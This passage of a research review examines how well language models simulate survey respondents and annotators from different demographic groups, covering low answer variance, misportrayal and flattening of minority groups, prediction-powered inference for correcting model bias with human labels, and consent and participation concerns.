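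This undermines silicon sampling, which treats each call as a random draw from a persona's possible answers. Jang and colleagues tested it on 100 OpinionQA questions with 100 personas. When they repeated a smaller set of calls 50 times, 57% of the persona–question pairs produced the same answer every time. The combined answers missed the real distribution by 46% on the measure above. Asking the model once per question to describe the public's answers, with no personas, reduced this error to 22%. Varying the question wording and option order also reduced the error, but only by about a fifth.

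Simulation distorts minority answers most. Suppose each member of a group has a 30% chance of preferring answer B. A simulation with one persona per member could return A for all of them. It would return B only where some detail in a persona changed the model's answer, and then it would return B for nearly everyone with that detail. Disagreement within a group therefore disappears or turns into disagreement between groups. Park and colleagues' newer results fit this pattern. With demographic personas, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. Adding interviews and survey answers lowered it to 0.38.

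Other recent tests also found that simulated responses vary less than human ones. Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents with GPT-5.4. The model estimated average opinions moderately well but understated how much opinions varied.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings predicted by 23 open models with the full distribution of each demographic group's ratings for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. In one example, four men rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale. Four women gave it the same average, but their ratings were 1, 1, 3 and 5. When the researchers told Llama 70B to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability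 on 1 and almost none on 5, so the simulated ratings barely represented the woman who found the comment very offensive.

Adding a demographic profile moved the predicted distribution closer to the group's for five of the study's 12 instruction-tuned models, moved it further away for five and made no difference for two. Women's offensiveness ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by about 4% of the scale. For Black annotators, models were more accurate on average without a profile than with the correct one.

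Reasoning may not help models predict disagreement either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This kind of reasoning made their predictions significantly worse on the items where people disagreed most.

The practical remedy is to prompt the model for the distribution of labels and then sample from it with a random-number generator. If that distribution is accurate, the minority view gets its proper share of the labels, though those labels won't necessarily be assigned to the people who hold it.

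### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Developers can remove a model's average bias if they collect some human labels. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines a model's predictions for many items with human labels for a few of them. Write f(x) for the model's prediction on item x and y for a human label. The model predicts all N items, people label a random n of them, and the estimate of the average human judgment is:

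estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x) + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x))

The first sum runs over all N items and the second over the n labelled ones. The second term measures the model's average error and corrects for it. Suppose a model predicts that a group would find 40% of 10,000 comments toxic. Members of the group label 200 of the comments, chosen at random, and the model's predictions for these are 12 percentage points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 28%.

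If the labelled comments and the people who label them are random samples, the estimate is right on average, however bad the model is. With enough labels, a 95% confidence interval will also contain the true value about 95% of the time. A better model only makes the interval narrower. When N is large, the variance of the estimate is about Var(y − f)/n, compared with Var(y)/n for human labels alone. If the predictions follow the labels closely enough to halve the variance, 200 labels give the same precision as 400 without the model. Predictions unrelated to the labels add noise, and the developers would do better to ignore them.

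The guarantee covers an average over many items. If a model gives one number for the whole group, it doesn't improve the estimate for a single comment, because the number cancels out of the formula and leaves the mean of the human labels. The method also doesn't correct individual predictions, so a developer who uses them as training labels still trains on their errors.

A correction for the whole population also does not carry over to the groups within it. Suppose a model is right on average about a majority that makes up 90% of the population, and 30 points too high about the remaining 10%. Its overall error is 3 points. Subtracting 3 points fixes the population estimate but leaves the minority's estimate 27 points too high. Correcting the minority's estimate requires labels from its members, and a random sample of 200 people would include only about 20 of them. If 30% of the minority find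 the comments toxic, 20 labels on their own give a standard error of about 10 points, and getting it below 5 takes more than 80. A good model reduces the number of labels needed, but models tend to be least accurate for small groups. The developers therefore have to recruit extra members of the minority, whom crowdwork platforms often reach poorly.

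## Which groups are misrepresented, and what is lost when their members are not asked?

Developers have the strongest reason to simulate the groups they find hardest to recruit, but models represent several of these groups especially badly. A model may misportray a group by simulating an outsider's idea of it, or flatten the group by making its members more alike than they really are. Even a perfectly accurate simulation would be open to a separate objection, that the people it represents had no part in producing the answers.

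### Members, outsiders and models

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders imitating them. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the US through Prolific, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also told four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) to answer from the perspective of each identity. They collected 100 answers to each question from every group and every model.

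The researchers converted each free-text answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. They then checked whether a model's answer was closer to the nearest answer from a member or from an imitator. They applied six such measures to four models, which gave 24 comparisons per group for a question about what it is like to belong to that group in America, and 48 for two political questions. The table shows how often the model was significantly closer to the imitators.

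| Persona | Life as a member of the group | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

Only non-binary people and people with impaired vision had a majority on both kinds of question. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, it answered the immigration question by explaining that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, even though a person's eyesight may have nothing to do with their views on border policy.

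Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to models' training text, which rarely includes details about its authors' identities. A blind woman writing about immigration usually has no reason to mention that she is blind. Text containing the words "blind person" is often about blind people and may well be written by someone sighted, so a prompt with those words makes the model more likely to draw on outsiders' descriptions. The same explanation applies to White people, who rarely mention their own race because they see it as the norm.

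If this is right, names should work better than group labels, because authors attach their names to their own writing. When the researchers replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of real members, though not all the way. Names helped less for White personas. They also can't help with non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the two groups that the models misportrayed most consistently, because a name doesn't reveal either trait. PERSONA's human check, which relied on imitators, would miss this kind of misportrayal.

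### Why simulated members are too alike

The models flattened nearly every group, giving less varied answers than people did. This was true of all four models on almost every measure, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five answer categories in 100 attempts. Models playing non-binary people often described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored. But one real participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

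Raising the temperature did not solve this. At 1.4, GPT-4 matched people on the variety of its word sequences, but only because its text had become incoherent, and it still fell short on the other three measures. Most people give the same answer when asked a question twice, but Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that higher temperature, added backstories and instructions to hold mixed views all made simulated people less consistent. On one open model, reliability fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Real variety comes mostly from different people holding different views fairly steadily, which random answers do not reproduce.

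Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards likely answers. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, put a similar argument in mathematical form. Suppose a share p of a group holds opinion A, the rest hold opinion B, and the model answers A with probability q. The chance that its answer matches a random member's is:

match = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If more than half of a group would answer A, a model is more likely to match a randomly chosen member the more often it answers A, so its best strategy is to answer A every time. In a group where 70% would answer A and 30% would answer B, always answering A matches 70% of members, while answering A 70% of the time matches 58% on average.

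This explains flattening if training rewards a model for matching people's answers, but the first and longest stage of training uses a different reward. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy. For the same two opinions, its expected value is:

loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q equals p. For the 70/30 group it is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, so pretraining penalises a model for ignoring the minority. Later training is therefore a more likely cause of flattening, which fits Jang and colleagues' results for OLMo 2. If so, developers might be able to reduce flattening by changing the later training. Misportrayal would be harder to fix because it comes from the text itself.

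### How differences between groups grow or vanish

A model that always gives a group's most common answer also distorts the differences between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size each answer two yes-or-no questions.

| | Group 1: yes | Group 2: yes | Gap | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, people | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 4% |
| Question 1, model | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |
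| Question 2, people | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 5% |
| Question 2, model | 100% | 100% | 0 points | – |

On the first question, all the disagreement within the groups turns into disagreement between them. On the second, both groups lean the same way, so an equally large gap between them disappears. Real models are less extreme than this, but recent studies have found that they can both exaggerate and understate differences between groups.

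Models tend to exaggerate political differences. Bang and colleagues found that on one US survey, the gap between the Democrats and Republicans simulated by GPT-6.1-Sol was 2.23 times the human gap, while the spread of answers within each party was only 0.41 times the human spread. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models' answers with people's answers to a US survey and to a values survey covering 63 countries. Americans' politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers. Overall, the gaps between groups were two to four times as large in the models' answers as in people's.

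Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite tendency. Their models, given each respondent's demographic profile and eight of their earlier answers, made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin. Giving models real answers may explain some of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results, but the table shows that a single tendency can also exaggerate some differences and understate others, so developers can't correct for it simply by shrinking every simulated gap.

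Wang, Shan and Ku also tested where simulated differences come from by combining each respondent's earlier answers with a randomly chosen person's profile. The differences depended more on the label in the profile than on the respondent's own answers. So a simulated panel can reproduce well-known group differences, a common validation test, without representing the individuals in it.

Wang and colleagues' third concern is that prompting with identity labels essentialises identity, treating it as a fixed trait that determines how someone thinks. In their tests, GPT-4 opened messages with "Hey girl!" when prompted as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when prompted as a White man. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) found in *CoMPosT* that GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were especially prone to caricature. Some teams use demographic personas only to get a wider range of responses,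 for example when looking for possible harms of a new app. Wang and colleagues found them unnecessary for this, because personas based on personality types, star signs or random biographies could produce at least as wide a range.

### Have newer models fixed the problem?

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same limitations if developers kept training them the same way. They made no claim about other methods, such as pretraining with human feedback or training on text that records its author's identity. PLURAL's grounding in survey data is a partial step towards the latter.

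Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the prediction about flattening. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built digital twins of its survey panel members from their profiles and earlier answers. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and colleagues report that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. The errors about Republicans show that groups that are neither small nor disadvantaged can also be poorly represented.

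*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared persona answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the US and Canada. The persona answers were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. A model can do worse than the average even when it correctly predicts whether a group agrees more or less than respondents overall. For example, if 50% of all respondents agree with a statement and 45% of a group does, the average is off by 5 points for that group, while a model that exaggerates the difference and predicts 30% is off by 15.

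The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and different models sometimes distorted the same group differently on the same question. These results show that a persona can make an estimate worse when a survey of the general population already exists. They are consistent with Amin and colleagues' finding that a model can estimate a group's mean as well as a few of its members can, because a survey average draws on many more people.

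In Chen and colleagues' tests, the most capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. GPT-6.1-Sol was also the most extreme of the three models that Bang and colleagues tested, though it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more uniform. Results were more favourable in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), where Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 scored 79 to 83% at predicting the direction of 382 group differences, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Newer models can clearly predict something about how groups differ, but the direction of a difference is easier to predict than its size.

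These comparisons use members' survey answers and no imitations by outsiders, so they leave open whether newer models still misportray groups.

### The exception for labelling

Most of this evidence concerns opinions and life experiences. Wang and colleagues got different results for annotation. They asked people of different races to explain whether three messages were toxic, and people of different genders to put text in a more positive light. They found no misportrayal on these tasks, because neither real identities nor personas changed the answers much. They concluded that simulation may be permissible for some labelling, such as datasets that would cost too much to label by hand.

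This concession is important, but it rests on few items and covers only race and gender. It also doesn't show that the simulated labels were accurate, and the models' answers were still less varied than people's. A persona that barely changes the labels does little harm, but it doesn't add much of the diversity that pluralistic alignment needs.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested labelling on a larger scale, with 43,402 human ratings. Without a persona, all 23 models gave ratings closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. Adding a demographic profile moved instruction-tuned models towards the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where specifying two attributes made it worse.

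Base models, which have had no instruction training, did not show this asymmetry, so instruction training may be the cause. But without a persona, the average gap between how well base models fit White and Black annotators was almost twice as large as for instruction-tuned models.

### What participation adds

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) would object to using a model in place of people even if it could predict every group's labels perfectly. In *The illusion of artificial inclusion*, they reviewed proposals for replacing human participants and found motives such as cutting costs and making data more diverse. They argue that replacement conflicts with the values behind involving people, such as representation and inclusion.

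A participant can refuse a task or withdraw because of how a developer plans to use the answers, but nobody asks the members of a simulated group for consent. Digital twins also raise a privacy problem, since they put a real person's survey record to a new use. In Wang, Shan and Ku's sample from Pew's panel, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and the details and answers together singled out 90%.

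Simulating a group also gives the developer power over how the group is described and what it is asked, with no member there to object. Wang and colleagues compare this with the history of others speaking for disabled people. Caretakers and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. Wang and colleagues also warn that cheap predictions could make asking people seem like a needless expense. Pew Research Center holds that asking real people about their views is central to polling, even if AI learns to imitate their answers more accurately.

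*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what participants can contribute. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on statements and could add their own. The final list included a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which had no close match in the principles Anthropic had written itself.

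A language model could have proposed that principle too. But the developers needed a vote to learn that the public supported it, and a simulated vote would have given no one any influence over the result. This argument is weaker for ordinary annotation. A crowdworker who chooses between responses A and B can't propose a third or change the question, so replacing that worker takes away less influence than replacing someone who helps decide the rules.

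Human panels exclude people too, as PRISM did with anyone who spoke no English, and defenders of simulation can point this out. But people missing from online panels are often missing from online text as well. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and a model has little writing by these people to learn from.

A stronger argument for simulation is that labelling can distress annotators, especially when they have to read abuse aimed at their own group. Wang and colleagues accept this as a possible reason to use simulation. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that personas distorted minority groups' judgments most on the offensiveness task, so the people whom simulation would spare the most distress may also be the ones it represents worst.

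Simulation can also supplement people instead of replacing them, for example in pilot studies. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) found that workers were less sceptical than researchers about using digital twins in crowd work. Both groups thought that twins could reduce fatigue on repetitive tasks if the people involved kept control over how the twins were used.
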